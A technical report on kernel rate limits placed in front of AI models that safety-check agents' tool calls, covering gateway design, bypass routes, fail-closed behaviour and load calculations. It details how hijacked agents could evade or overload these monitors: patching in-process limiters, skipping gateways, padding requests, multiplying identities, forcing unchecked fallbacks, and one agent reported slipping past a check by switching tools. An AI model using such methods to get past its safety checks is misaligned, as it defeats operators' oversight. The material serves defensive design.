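# Kernel rate limits on calls to AI components, and whether they stop adversarial agents from exhausting resources

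## Agents, safety checks and rate limits

A kernel rate limit on an AI component caps how often a program can call an AI model that the operating system consults. The kernel counts the calls. It is the most privileged part of an operating system, and ordinary programs cannot alter it. In these designs the program is an AI agent, and the model checks whether the agent's next action is safe. Because the kernel keeps the count, an agent that has gone wrong or been taken over should be unable to raise its own cap or skip the count. It is less clear whether the limit stops the agent from exhausting the model's capacity.

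An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in coding agents. The model reads the conversation so far and writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and its arguments, for example a shell command. The software around the model parses the request, starts a process to execute it, and returns the output to the model, which picks the next step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents and found that each user instruction led to about eleven tool calls on average.

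Tool calls can delete files, publish secrets or take down a production system, so something should review them before they run. People are bad at this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. In the company's experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while a model that reviewed the same commands caught 89%. Anthropic began making that model the default reviewer in August 2026, and the maker of the code editor Cursor has made a similar change for its new users. In this report, the AI component is a model that reviews tool calls, and a safety check is its judgement on one call.

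### One tool call, start to finish

In a kernel-limited design, an agent cannot itself run a command, such as one that empties a build directory. It can only send the request to a gateway, a component outside the agent through which all its calls must go. The gateway first runs checks that need little compute: whether the request is well formed, whether the agent may use the tool, and whether it has calls left under its cap. If the request passes, the gateway sends the command to the AI component, which returns a verdict. The gateway then runs or refuses the command, and the agent's model receives the outcome before choosing its next step. Son (2026) built a prototype operating system along these lines in *Governed MCP*. In Claude Code, by contrast, the program that runs the agent requests the verdict or Anthropic's server supplies it, and the kernel of the user's machine has no part in the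 decision.

The cap comes before the check because the check is by far the slowest step on the gateway's side. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a two-stage filter. Fixed rules take 0.1 milliseconds per call. A small language model then checks the calls that the rules let through, which takes about 800 milliseconds, or 8,000 times as long. The model is slow because it has to read the whole question and then write its answer one token (a unit of text, roughly a short word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model.

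The length of the answer therefore matters a good deal. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports that a checker that explains its decisions wrote 78 tokens on average and took 1.57 seconds. A different model on the same type of graphics processor wrote three tokens, in effect just "safe" or "unsafe", and took 0.15 seconds. Times from different studies are hard to compare because the hardware differs. The checker in *StepGuard* (2026), for example, wrote about 195 tokens in only 0.6 seconds. Such delays are tolerable in ordinary use. StepGuard's checks took 7.24% of total task time on a standard set of agent tasks.

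A check does not always take longer than the tool call it judges. Zheng and colleagues measured file reads and edits at under half a second, which is less than most of these checks take, but shell commands averaged four to six seconds. The more important difference is where the work runs. A tool call mostly occupies the agent's own container, on a processor that Zheng and colleagues found largely idle. The check occupies a model that many agents may share, and that model can need a lot of hardware. The judge in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) ran on two 96-gigabyte graphics processors and still took 1.2 seconds per judgement. An agent trying to overload the AI component can also choose its calls, so it can send those that take the least work and still trigger a check.

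Designers try to avoid making safety checks. Claude Code skips them for file reads and for most edits in the working directory. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that for other calls, the model first gives a one-token yes or no, and reasons at length only about the calls this first pass flags. On Anthropic's internal traffic, the first pass flagged 8.5% of harmless calls. Agent-Sentry settles all but 3.1% of decisions with rules, which cuts the added time per run from 2.40 seconds to 0.073. Gomes and McPeak likewise report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that only a small share of actions in Cursor need review. However, their reviewing model may open files in the workspace before it decides, so one check can involve several steps.

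These savings are averages over honest traffic. An attacker who learns which calls reach the model can send only those calls, and can word them to look dangerous enough for the long reasoning stage. Such traffic would undo Agent-Sentry's saving of about 33 to 1. This is an inference from how the savings arise, since none of these sources measured that case.

### The token bucket

The usual algorithm for a rate limit is the token bucket. The limiter keeps a bucket of permits for each caller and adds new ones at a fixed rate of *r* per second, up to a maximum of *b*. Each call uses one permit. If the bucket is empty, the call is over the limit.

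This gives a firm bound. Take any period of *t* seconds. At its start the bucket holds at most *b* permits, and during it at most *r·t* more arrive. Callers cannot spend permits that do not exist, so

calls that pass in *t* seconds ≤ *b* + *r·t*.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer networks, proves the same result by tracking what remains in the bucket. For a sender that starts with a full bucket and keeps it busy, the amount remaining equals the ceiling minus the amount sent so far. Since the amount remaining can't be negative, the sender can't exceed the ceiling.

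With *b* = 20 and *r* = 10 per second, at most 20 + 10 × 60 = 620 calls pass in a minute. A caller reaches that limit by emptying a full bucket at once and then sending one call every tenth of a second. The burst allowance triples the nominal rate over a single second, to 30 calls, but adds about 3% over a minute. A steady 15 calls per second drains a full bucket by a net five permits per second, so the kernel refuses no calls for about four seconds and then refuses one in three.

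The bound applies to a single bucket, so if each of 50 agents has its own, the group may make 31,000 calls in a minute. According to the textbook chapter, the combined burst reaches its full size only if every sender bursts at the same instant, which is unlikely among independent senders. Agents under one attacker's control, however, can time their bursts to coincide. Whether the AI component can keep up with the calls that pass also depends on its capacity, the number of safety checks it can complete per second.

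A limiter also needs a rule for calls that arrive when the bucket is empty. It can delay them, drop them, or let them through marked as lower priority. The Linux limiter for network traffic, documented in Arch Linux's *TC(8)* manual page, holds them in a queue up to a set length, while Son's gateway refuses them.

### Permits, text and budgets

Networking books call the permits "tokens", but these are different from tokens of text. One permit allows one call, however much text the model must process. Zhu and colleagues found that in the median step of a coding agent, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens of stored conversation, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. A limiter that counts only calls would treat that step the same as a one-line question. Safety checks also vary in size, since in Claude Code each separate check includes part of the conversation along with the proposed action.

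Commercial services deal with this by counting several things at once. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page sets separate caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, all with token buckets. On the company's Start tier, a customer of the model Claude Fable 5.2 may send 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute. That works out at 125 tokens per request, so for anything longer the cap on text bites first. (Text that the service has stored from earlier requests does not count towards the input cap, although the customer still pays a reduced price for it.)

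Unlike a rate limit, a budget caps the total that a task or customer may consume, however slowly. The bucket in the example above would let a caller make 864,020 calls in a day and nearly as many the next. A budget of 1,000 calls would stop that caller permanently after the thousandth, but would not prevent all 1,000 from arriving in the same second. Anthropic uses both rate limits and budgets. On the Start tier, a customer's access pauses for the rest of the month once spending reaches $500.

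Budgets are hard to set well because session costs vary widely. Zhu and colleagues priced the sessions in their logs at the providers' list prices and got $0.61 for the median session and $178 for the 99th percentile. With a budget large enough for the 99th-percentile session, an ordinary session that ran out of control could cost nearly 300 times the usual amount.

### What runs out, and who uses it up

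"Resource exhaustion" covers three harms. The AI component can slow down or stop for everyone who shares it. The bill can grow, even while the service runs well. When the component is itself a safeguard, safety checks may not run, because the component has no capacity left or the limiter has no permits left. Anthropic's page on rate limits lists two aims, reducing accidental overspending and dividing resources fairly, which address the first two harms. A limiter can work well against one harm and badly against another. For example, a loose cap on each agent may keep the service up for weeks while the bill climbs.

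The excess calls can come from three places. One is a hijacked agent, which pursues an attacker's goal, typically because it has read planted instructions in a web page or file and followed them. (Anthropic's engineers also list a model with a goal of its own among the reasons for dangerous actions, but wrote that they did not see this in practice. To a limiter the two would look alike.)

A faulty agent can also get stuck in a loop. In 28 of 33 tasks with one model and 108 of 111 with another, Zheng and colleagues found runs of three or more consecutive commands that executed the same test. The longest run had 56 retries. Much of this was presumably ordinary work, since programmers also rerun a test after changing something, and a count of calls cannot distinguish that from a faulty loop.

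The last is an outsider who feeds bad data to an honest agent. The agent still works on its user's task, but the data makes the task longer. For example, a tool may keep returning errors, or a document may seem to need one more lookup. A safety check may pass each of the agent's calls because each one seems reasonable.

Designers must also decide whether a system refuses a tool call that nobody can check (fail-closed) or allows it (fail-open). Son's gateway is fail-closed, so if the model is unavailable, it refuses every tool call on the system until the model recovers. Claude Code does some of each. According to Anthropic's documentation, it denies an action when the server returns no verdict. But if the reviewing model is unavailable when a subagent (a helper that the main agent has started) finishes its work, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work.

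An attacker who exhausts the AI component stops everyone's work if the system fails closed, and gets actions past the safety check if it fails open. The rate limit raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Once an agent has spent its permits, its next tool call either does not run or runs unchecked. If the call does not run, only that agent and its user are harmed, as long as the other agents have their own permits and the AI component has enough spare capacity to serve them.

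### The question and the evidence

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a rate limit in the kernel stops adversarial agents from causing any of the three harms, or under what conditions. Such a test would put the limit in front of an AI component, have many hostile agents call it, and record the effects on the service, the bill and the safety checks.

The existing evidence covers only parts of the question. Arguments from system design address whether an agent can get around the limit, and published speeds allow a rough estimate of how much load the permitted calls could still create. Tests of working limiters show whether they count calls correctly in practice. Attack experiments measure how much work an adversary can cause with a few calls, which a cap on calls would not catch, and defence experiments test limits on total work instead. Logs of real agents show how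 much honest use a given cap would obstruct, and incident reports show which of these failures have already happened.

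## The design argument for putting the limit in the kernel

A rate limit is a stored count plus code that checks it before each call. An attacker can get past it by changing the count or by finding a route that skips the code. Designers put the limit in the kernel to prevent both. This does not stop an attacker who stays under the limit but still requests too many resources.

### A limit falls with the program that contains it

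The easiest place to put a limit is in a library that the agent's own program loads. Son lists three ways around such a library, none of which requires a bug in the library. The program can skip the library and call the system directly. It can overwrite the checking function with one that approves everything, which Python allows because the library and the agent share the same memory. Or it can let the check run and then change the answer from "refused" to "allowed" before any other code reads it. An even simpler way around a rate limiter is to reset its count to zero.

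All of this requires the agent to run code. A language model only writes text, so a hijacked model whose one tool looks up the weather can't patch anything. But a coding agent normally has a shell, and shell commands that run under the agent program's user account can edit the library's files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four widely used open-source agents and found that in all four, the file-access controls had the same privileges as the code that processes input. Microsoft acknowledges the issue in its own Agent Governance Toolkit, which it describes as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation" (quoted in *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo et al., 2026).

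Even an unmodified library counts only the calls that go through it. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) repeat a story from the launch of a competing product, Galileo Agent Control, about a production agent that got past a check on its output by using a different tool to take the action.

A limiter inside the AI service is out of the agent's reach and can count every agent's calls. But the service constantly processes text from attackers, using a large amount of code, and someone who exploits a flaw in that code can control the count as well as the rest of the service. Planted text that only persuades the model to answer "safe" does not change the count. The limiter also acts late, because the service has to accept a request before it can refuse it.

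### The reference monitor

The argument for moving such checks into a protected place is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel working for the US Air Force, which studied computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel's main concern was malicious users, who have legitimate accounts but write programs to reach forbidden data or take over the machine. A hijacked agent is in much the same position, because it has a real account and real tools but pursues someone else's goals.

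The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with it, that it always runs, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If designers suspend the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

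Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that protection switched off, so the check did not always run. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

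In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement that the check always run "complete mediation", a name still used today. They also counted "denial of use" as a security violation, alongside unauthorised reading and changing of data. Their examples include crashing a system and disrupting its scheduling, so resource exhaustion has been part of this tradition from early on. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) concluded that their principle of least privilege had become a staple of security practice, but simplicity and complete mediation had not caught on.

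A rate limit needs a bit more than Anderson's monitor. The monitor can use a fixed table of which users may read or write which files. A limiter's decision depends on what the caller did recently, so it must keep a count for each caller and be certain who each caller is. Anderson noted that the monitor concept presupposes positive identification of every user at all times. Identification is harder with agents than with people at terminals, because one agent can start others, each perhaps with a full bucket of its own.

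### Governed MCP, layer by layer

Son's Governed MCP applies these ideas to tool calls. The name refers to the Model Context Protocol, a common format for tool calls that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The prototype is part of Anima OS, an experimental operating system that Son wrote in the programming language Rust. Agents run in a sandbox as WebAssembly, a portable form of compiled code, and have no way to address the kernel's memory. They can only use the 18 functions that the kernel offers them. When an agent calls a tool, the kernel takes the request through six layers:

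1. It parses the request and compares it with the tool's declared format. Requests with an unknown tool, a missing field or the wrong type of argument stop here.
2. It looks up the agent's trust tier. There are four tiers, and an agent of unverified origin in the lowest one can't run system shell commands, whatever the arguments.
3. It takes a permit from the agent's token bucket for that tool. Son's examples are 10 web fetches and 1 shell command per second.
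4. It scans the arguments for known attack patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions" or suspiciously long encoded text.
5. It asks the model whether the call is dangerous. To save time, the kernel compares how strongly the model leans towards "Safe" or "Dangerous" as its next word and does not wait for a written answer. It refuses the call if the model picks "Dangerous" with more than 90% confidence. Between 70% and 90% it allows the call and logs a warning.
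6. It applies 12 fixed rules, for example that no agent may run a shell command on the system's password file.

A refusal at any layer is final.

Because the limiter comes before the slow model check, a call over the limit costs the kernel little more than a table lookup.

The order has other effects too. A malformed request fails before it reaches the limiter, so an agent can send any number of them and the kernel will parse each one. This takes little work because requests are typically under a kilobyte. Refused calls leave a log record like any others, and the log buffer holds about 30,000 records before the oldest go to disk, so a flood of refusals still causes some disk writes. A call that the pattern scan or the model rejects has already used its permit, so a hijacked agent's rejected calls reduce the allowance left for its user's real task.

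Each agent has a separate bucket for each tool, so the load one agent puts on the model is the sum across all its tools. The two tools in Son's examples add up to 11 checks a second, about four times what the prototype's model can handle, and a second agent doubles that. Son describes no cap on the total for all agents.

### Routes around the gateway

To find out whether the gateway always runs, Son wrote a test program that lists the direct routes from agents and other programs to the system, along with the check on each. There are 59: 18 functions for sandboxed agents, 20 tools, and 21 system calls (the requests ordinary programs make to a kernel). The gateway mediates 43 of them. Ten others only read harmless information or touch no protected resource. The remaining six are system calls (put, fetch, kv_set, kv_get, send_msg and recv_msg) that reach real resources without passing the gateway.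 Son plans to close these six routes and has withdrawn an earlier claim of complete mediation across 123 routes.

Sandboxed agents can't make system calls, so the gap concerns only programs that run outside the sandbox. Under Anderson's rule on exceptions, the operator has to treat any such program as part of the security apparatus. The gap matters less for the load on the AI component, because a call that skips the gateway triggers no safety check and so takes none of the model's time. However, the program can then act unchecked and use storage and messaging without a limit.

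The count comes from one run of a test that the system's only author wrote, and outside attackers have not yet tried to break the gateway in an organised study. It also depends on Cranelift, the compiler that turns the agents' bytecode into machine code, having no exploitable bugs. Son points out that researchers documented several between 2021 and 2023. Still, a list of routes that names the six failures is more useful than the usual claim that a gateway can't be bypassed.

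### A model inside the kernel

Anima OS also runs the model in the kernel, which weakens the argument for putting the limit there. The limit was supposed to survive an attack on the AI service because the two were separate. In Son's system, the limiter, the model and the inference code all have kernel privileges, so an attacker who took control through a flaw in the inference code would also control the bucket counts. Son places kernel exploits outside the threat model. The system also loads the model file without checking a signature, so anyone able to swap the file could change every verdict, though not the counts.

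The agent still can't touch any of this from its sandbox, which is probably the protection that matters most often. The limiter also runs before the model and takes no input from it, so text that manipulates the model can't raise the cap.

Son's kernel does less well on Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small. It has about 194,000 lines. A line of Rust usually compiles to several machine instructions, so the kernel is probably larger than the operating system that Anderson judged too big to verify. The token bucket is tiny, but the rest of the kernel runs with the same privileges.

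Other designers keep the model out of the components that a system's security depends on. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, exclude the inference engine because its outputs may be wrong or under an attacker's influence. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, built a similar design on ordinary Linux. A model suggests which files a task may read and which it must never send over the network. A person makes the final choice, and small programs inside the kernel enforce it without consulting the model again. All 570 runs of their 19 security tests passed. File-heavy workloads ran 12 to 13% slower in a virtual machine and 36 to 62% slower on a physical one. ContractWarden has no rate limit, but a token bucket would be a modest addition to the tracking it already does.

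### A gateway outside the kernel

A limit can be out of the agent's reach without being in the kernel. Despite its name, the system that Dobrin and Chmiel built is an ordinary process, separate from the agent. They require four things of such a control:

- it runs in a different process from the agent;
- it sits on the only path between the agent and any action that matters;
- it refuses when anything goes wrong;
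- it leaves signed evidence that outsiders can check.

In their tests, all 6,240 attempts to get an unauthorised approval failed. The tests covered forged and replayed permissions, not overload. The design checks authority, and no rate limiter is described, but one could be placed at the same point.

The idea has a precedent in the "protected subsystems" that Saltzer and Schroeder described, collections of programs and data that other programs can use only through fixed entry points. They discussed these as something users could build themselves to enforce rules that the operating system did not offer.

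Credentials make the case stronger. If the AI service accepts only requests with a secret key, and only the gateway has that key, an agent that finds another route to the service gains very little, because the service rejects its requests before the model does any work. Nobody then has to prove that every other network route is closed. Some existing products do part of this. Pirch and colleagues found that NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper for agents, keeps credentials out of the agent's direct reach and runs the whole agent in a sandbox, although the agent can still register arbitrary tools. Credentials don't help with actions that need none, such as deleting a local file, so the safety check itself still needs the sandbox.

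A gateway of this kind is also easier to build and fix. Sharma and Shah list low-risk adoption, quick changes and portability between Linux and Windows among its advantages, and a larger attack surface and slower development among the disadvantages of kernel extensions. A bug in a separate gateway need not compromise the whole machine. A gateway can also be easier to verify. Dobrin and Chmiel wrote a small function that decides whether to let a call go ahead after earlier failures, and proved its behaviour for every possible input.

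The kernel of an ordinary operating system also can't readily tell one request to a model from ten, because it handles connections and bytes, which are often encrypted. Sharma and Shah note that accounting for individual calls to an online service requires cooperation from a layer above the kernel. Son avoids this problem only because a tool call in Anima OS is itself a request to the kernel.

A host gateway, by contrast, depends on its configuration. Sharma and Shah warn that agents can bypass it if they have tools or network access outside it, and describe blocking all direct connections as feasible but delicate. Dobrin and Chmiel's software will not build when one of its checkpoints is missing, which helps, but they still assume the operator's host and network are sound. The gateway also competes with other programs for processor time and memory. In Dobrin and Chmiel's measurements at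 20 simultaneous requests, the slowest 1% of requests took about half a second, and a brief test at 100 gave worse results. They have not yet established how the system behaves when it is saturated.

The gateway depends on the kernel either way, because the kernel isolates processes and enforces the sandbox. The practical disagreement is over where to put the code that counts calls.

### Four placements, three attackers

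| Where the limit runs | Attacker controls one agent | Attacker exploits the AI service | Attacker runs many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent's process | Fails once the agent can run code with the library's privileges | Count survives | Fails, because each copy counts only its own agent |
| AI service | Holds if the service can identify callers | Fails with the service | Can hold, with a cap on the total |
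| Separate host gateway | Holds if the gateway is the only route or has the only credentials | Count survives | Can hold for agents on that machine, with a cap on their total |
| Kernel | Holds unless the agent exploits the kernel or finds a route that skips the count | Count survives if the model runs outside the kernel | Can hold for agents on that machine, with a cap on their total |

The kernel is clearly a better place for the limit than the agent's own library. Its advantage over a limit in the AI service is narrower and appears when someone exploits that service. The kernel's cap on calls would survive the exploit but do little to protect the service, because an attacker inside it can keep its processors busy or switch it off without sending any calls. Linux can also cap the processor time and memory that a group of processes uses. Applying such a cap to the service would help more,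 because it would keep the damage from spreading to the rest of the machine.

Against many agents, whose limit each call counts against matters more than where the limiter runs. The kernel is useful here because it records which process started which. Cui and colleagues use this record to pass restrictions from a process to its children, and a limiter could likewise count the children's calls against the parent's limit. But a host gateway can get similar information by querying the kernel for the process at the other end of a local connection, as the trusted background program in ContractWarden does.

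A limiter on a single machine can't cap the total load when agents on many machines share one remote AI service. Even if each kernel enforces its own cap correctly, the total grows with the number of machines. Only the service, or a gateway directly in front of it, can measure the whole load.

### When no verdict is available

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours failing closed over failing open, because it requires a positive reason for any access. Sharma and Shah also prefer to refuse access when the component that applies the policy is down. But Saltzer and Schroeder count denial of use as a violation too, so a designer who follows the principle prevents unauthorised use at the risk of denying legitimate use.

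Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge this and leave denial-of-service attacks on their gateway outside the threat model. They write that an attacker may exhaust the gateway, and that failing closed makes the result an outage instead of a bypass, but the operator still has to deal with the outage. It would be a wide one, because agents refuse to start if they can't reach the gateway and stop taking consequential actions if it stays unreachable for longer than a set time. When the gateway has been failing, software on the agent's side, known as a circuit breaker, refuses calls for a cooldown period and then lets through one trial call at a time, so work can stay stopped for a while after a flood ends.

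In Son's gateway, one listed cause of a system-wide refusal is the model running out of the working memory that holds the text it has read. The limiter counts calls, not memory, so agents might cause this without exceeding their limits. Memory pressure can also end an agent's session. The kernel saves the conversation's state before each check, and if it can't restore that state afterwards, it ends the session and the conversation is lost.

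Letting fewer calls depend on the model can reduce the damage. A system like Agent-Sentry, which decides most calls with rules, could keep most work going during an outage and refuse only the calls that the model would have judged. In Son's pipeline, every call that clears the earlier layers needs the model, so an outage stops all work.

Falling back on rules for all calls would be much riskier. Son wrote and labelled 101 test calls, 37 of them dangerous. The full pipeline stopped 30 of the dangerous calls, while the rules alone stopped 10. An attacker who could force this fallback by overloading the model would get 27 dangerous calls through instead of 7.

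### An older example: the Linux audit system

The Linux kernel has long been able to limit what it sends to a slower component. Its audit system records security-relevant events, such as a program opening a protected file, and passes them to a logging program outside the kernel. That program can fall behind. According to *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the tool that configures the audit system, an administrator can cap the number of messages per second and the number waiting in a queue. By default, the queue holds 64 messages and the rate limit is off.

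The administrator also chooses what the kernel does when a limit is exceeded. In silent mode, the kernel skips the record and carries on. In the default mode, it carries on but writes a message to the system log. In the third mode, it panics, which halts the machine. The manual page *audit_set_failure(3)* (Grubb, 2006) says the panic is meant to prevent use of the machine once audit events are lost. The auditctl page says secure environments will probably want this setting.

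So the designers of a mature kernel limiter left the choice to the administrator, with a default that keeps the machine running. The case for stopping is stronger with safety checks, because a skipped check may let a harmful action through, while a lost audit record leaves a gap in the evidence. Stopping has a drawback in the audit system too, because in panic mode a program that can generate records fast enough could presumably bring down the whole machine.

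To guard against tampering, an administrator can also lock the audit system's configuration, after which the kernel refuses and records any attempt to change it until someone reboots the machine. A locked limit on an AI component would be similarly hard for a hijacked agent to raise, but an operator who had set the limit too low would also have to reboot to raise it.

The audit rate limit protects the logging program from overload, but all programs on the system share it. One noisy program can use up the limit, and the kernel may then drop records about other programs.

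## Calculations: can permitted traffic still overload the safety check?

A limit that no agent can bypass still fails if it lets through more calls than the AI component can check. The calculations in this section are this report's own, based on the example limits and time per check that Son published for Governed MCP. Son has not tested the prototype under such loads, and leaves a study of 100 or more agents sharing one model to future work.

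With the default model, Qwen2.5-7B, one check takes 358 milliseconds. A single lock limits the model to one check at a time, so it can do 1 ÷ 0.358, or about 2.8, checks per second. Waiting calls are handled first come, first served, so a call from the most trusted agent waits behind every earlier call from the least trusted one.

The first version of the paper put capacity at 15 calls per second, because it used the time for one token as the time for a whole check. An agent that used both example limits in full would make 10 web fetches and 1 shell command per second, and those 11 calls fit within 15 but not within the corrected capacity of 2.8. Capacity also depends on the model. Mistral 7B takes 556 ms per check, which allows 1.8 checks per second. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically for safety classification, takes at least 851 ms, which allows at most about 1.2.

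### One agent that uses its full allowance

Suppose an attacking agent sends its 11 permitted calls every second without waiting for answers. The model finishes 2.8 of them, so the queue grows by 8.2 calls per second. After a minute, about 490 calls are waiting, and a new call from any agent waits about three minutes. If the attacker then stops, the queue takes about three minutes to clear, or about four and a half if other agents are sending a combined one call per second.

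Web fetches cause most of the overload. One shell command per second takes up 36% of the model's time, so the model can keep up with two agents that run only shell commands, but not three.

This example assumes an agent can have hundreds of calls outstanding. Son mentions that several of an agent's threads may queue at once but gives no maximum. The example also assumes the calls wait, because a long queue is not one of the failures that make the gateway refuse every call.

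The limiter still helps a great deal. The rule-based parts of the gateway take about 11 microseconds per call, so without a limit a program running a tight loop could in principle submit tens of thousands of calls per second. The limiter lets through 11 per second, and refusing a call over the limit takes about 2 microseconds, including the log record.

### Agents that wait for each answer

Many agents make one call at a time and wait for the result. Such an agent can't exceed 2.8 calls per second even if its tools take no time, so a limit of 10 per second never affects it. It can keep the model continuously busy, but it never has more than one check queued or running, so another caller waits at most 0.36 seconds for it.

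With a hundred of these agents, each call waits for 99 other checks and then its own, which takes 100 × 0.358, or about 36, seconds. Each agent then makes one call every 36 seconds, roughly 1/360 of its web-fetch limit, so the limiter refuses nothing. An honest agent in the same queue would spend more than six minutes on safety checks for an instruction that needs eleven tool calls, the average in Zhu and colleagues' logs.

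The hundred agents in this example send their next call as soon as they get an answer. Honest agents usually have to write some text first. Son puts a reasoning step at 50 to 500 tokens, which takes between 4 and 39 seconds at the prototype's speed. If 100 agents each spent 39 seconds between calls, and wrote their text on other hardware, they would request about 2.5 checks per second and barely stay within the safety check's capacity. Hostile agents can skip the writing because an agent in Anima OS is a program, and a few lines of code can repeat a call without a model composing it.

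### Longer calls take longer to check

The 358 ms figure comes from ordinary software running on the same machine, outside the Anima OS kernel. Inside the kernel, the average check on a set of 260 test actions took 2.6 seconds. The kernel's engine reads the prompt one token at a time, at 78.6 ms each, while the other software reads many tokens at once. At that rate, 2.6 seconds corresponds to about 33 tokens. The two runs used different prompts, so the ratio between their times doesn't cleanly measure how much slower the kernel is, but the 2.6-second figure was measured on the design in question. At 2.6 seconds per check, capacity falls to 23 checks per minute. One agent running one shell command per second, which was well within capacity in the earlier calculation, would send 2.6 times as many checks as the model can handle.

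The time also depends on the length of the agent's request. A one-kilobyte request, near the top of the usual range, holds roughly 250 tokens of English, which take about 20 seconds to read at 78.6 ms each. An attacker could reach that length by adding a long comment to a harmless shell command. If the attacker sent one such command per second, as the example limit allows, almost 19 minutes of work would be waiting in the queue after the first minute.

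Governed MCP's description mentions no truncation or maximum length for a call's arguments. If the code does have a limit, the time per check stops growing at that length, and that is the length to use when estimating the load.

A limiter could instead require more permits for longer requests, since the kernel has the whole request before the check starts. The limit would then apply to tokens of text, of which the kernel engine can process 12.7 per second. Length matters less on graphics processors because they process input tokens in parallel.

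### Capacity can shrink

More processor cores would not fix this. Son (2026), in *Elastic Gang*, measured the same model in the same operating system at 12.72 tokens per second on 8 cores and 12.83 on 16. Memory is the bottleneck, because the machine has to read nearly all of the model's 4.2 gigabytes from it to produce each token. Son calculates a minimum of about 55 ms per token on this hardware, so even perfect code would raise capacity by only about 40%.

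The same engine also generates the agents' text. A typical burst of 32 tokens takes 2.5 seconds, about as long as an average check in the kernel. If generating text takes half of the engine's time, only half is left for checks. Son describes no rate limit on generated text.

On an ordinary operating system, agents may be able to slow the model without calling it. Son ran a 7B model on an Ubuntu Linux machine alongside 24 programs that did nothing but use the processor. The model's speed dropped from 14.63 tokens per second to 0.235, a factor of 62. The threads that compute a token have to wait for each other many times, and Linux was pausing them independently. If reading a prompt slowed down by the same factor, a 358 ms check would take 22 seconds.

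Son treats this comparison as a rough guide because it rests on three runs per setting and a different engine. Tying the threads to fixed cores mostly restored the speed of a smaller model, although one of three runs still collapsed. A model on its own graphics processor would be much less exposed. But when a model shares processors with the agents, a cap on calls needs to be combined with a cap on the agents' processor time.

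### A condition for safe limits

Suppose each agent *i* has a bucket that holds at most *bᵢ* permits and refills at *rᵢ* per second. Let *c* be the longest time, in seconds, that any permitted check can take. In *t* seconds the agents can together send at most the sum of all their *bᵢ* + *rᵢ·t* checks, and each takes at most *c*. The model works off one second of this per second. Starting from an empty queue, the work still waiting is therefore at most

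*c* · Σ*bᵢ* + (*c* · Σ*rᵢ* − 1) · *t*.

The sum of all agents' permitted rates, multiplied by the maximum time per check, is *c* · Σ*rᵢ* seconds of work per second. If this is greater than 1, agents that use their full allowances can make the queue grow for as long as they like. If it is less than 1, the queue can never hold more than *c* · Σ*bᵢ* seconds of work.

With 20 agents and 358 ms per check, each agent may make one call every 7 seconds. At the kernel's average of 2.6 seconds per check, each may make one every 52 seconds. If agents can send 250-token arguments, each may make only one every six and a half minutes, because the condition uses the longest permitted check, not the average. Capping argument length therefore helps more than any tuning of the rate.

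Bursts can cause long waits even when the refill rates satisfy the condition. If each of the 20 buckets holds 20 permits, the agents can trigger 400 checks at once, and the last one waits more than two minutes. With one permit per bucket, the longest wait is about 7 seconds.

The operator should also keep the load below full capacity, because waits grow quickly near it. When calls arrive at random times and every check takes the same time *c*, the average wait is (*c* / 2) · *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of capacity in use. The wait is 0.2 seconds at 50% of capacity, 0.7 seconds at 80% and 3.4 seconds at 95%. Planning for 80% would allow each of the 20 agents one call every 9 seconds.

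Limits this tight waste capacity. If only two of the 20 agents are active, the gateway refuses their extra calls while the model sits idle 90% of the time. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) criticize the per-minute request limits of commercial services for the same reason in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*. Looser limits would waste less, but they rely on the agents not all being busy at once, and an attacker who controls many agents can make them busy at the same time.

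### More identities, more permits

The sum in the condition runs over every bucket, so an attacker who can create buckets can raise the total. With *N* identical buckets, the bound on calls becomes *N*(*b* + *r·t*). For example, a limit of one call every 7 seconds per agent was safe for 20 agents, but an attacker who runs 100 agents under it can send 14 calls per second, five times capacity.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a way for agents to maintain a shared knowledge base in which each new identity has only a small influence. It concedes that this limit protects less well against agents than against people, because a program needs almost no resources to create thousands of agents.

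Short-lived identities are worse if each one starts with a full bucket. An attacker who creates one new agent per second, spends its 20 permits and discards it sends 20 calls per second, seven times capacity, without waiting for a refill. A cap on how many agents may exist at once does not prevent this. New agents have to start with empty buckets or, better, draw on the bucket of whoever created them.

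*AgentValve* (2026) tested the second kind of cap on payments between agents. In a simulation, *m* fake identities sat behind one gateway whose connection to the honest agents had a capacity of one unit. Two simpler policies authorised *m* units in total, while the policy that capped the shared connection authorised one unit, however many identities there were. The same arithmetic applies to safety checks. If all of an attacker's calls must pass through one point, a cap there limits their total regardless of how many identities the attacker uses.

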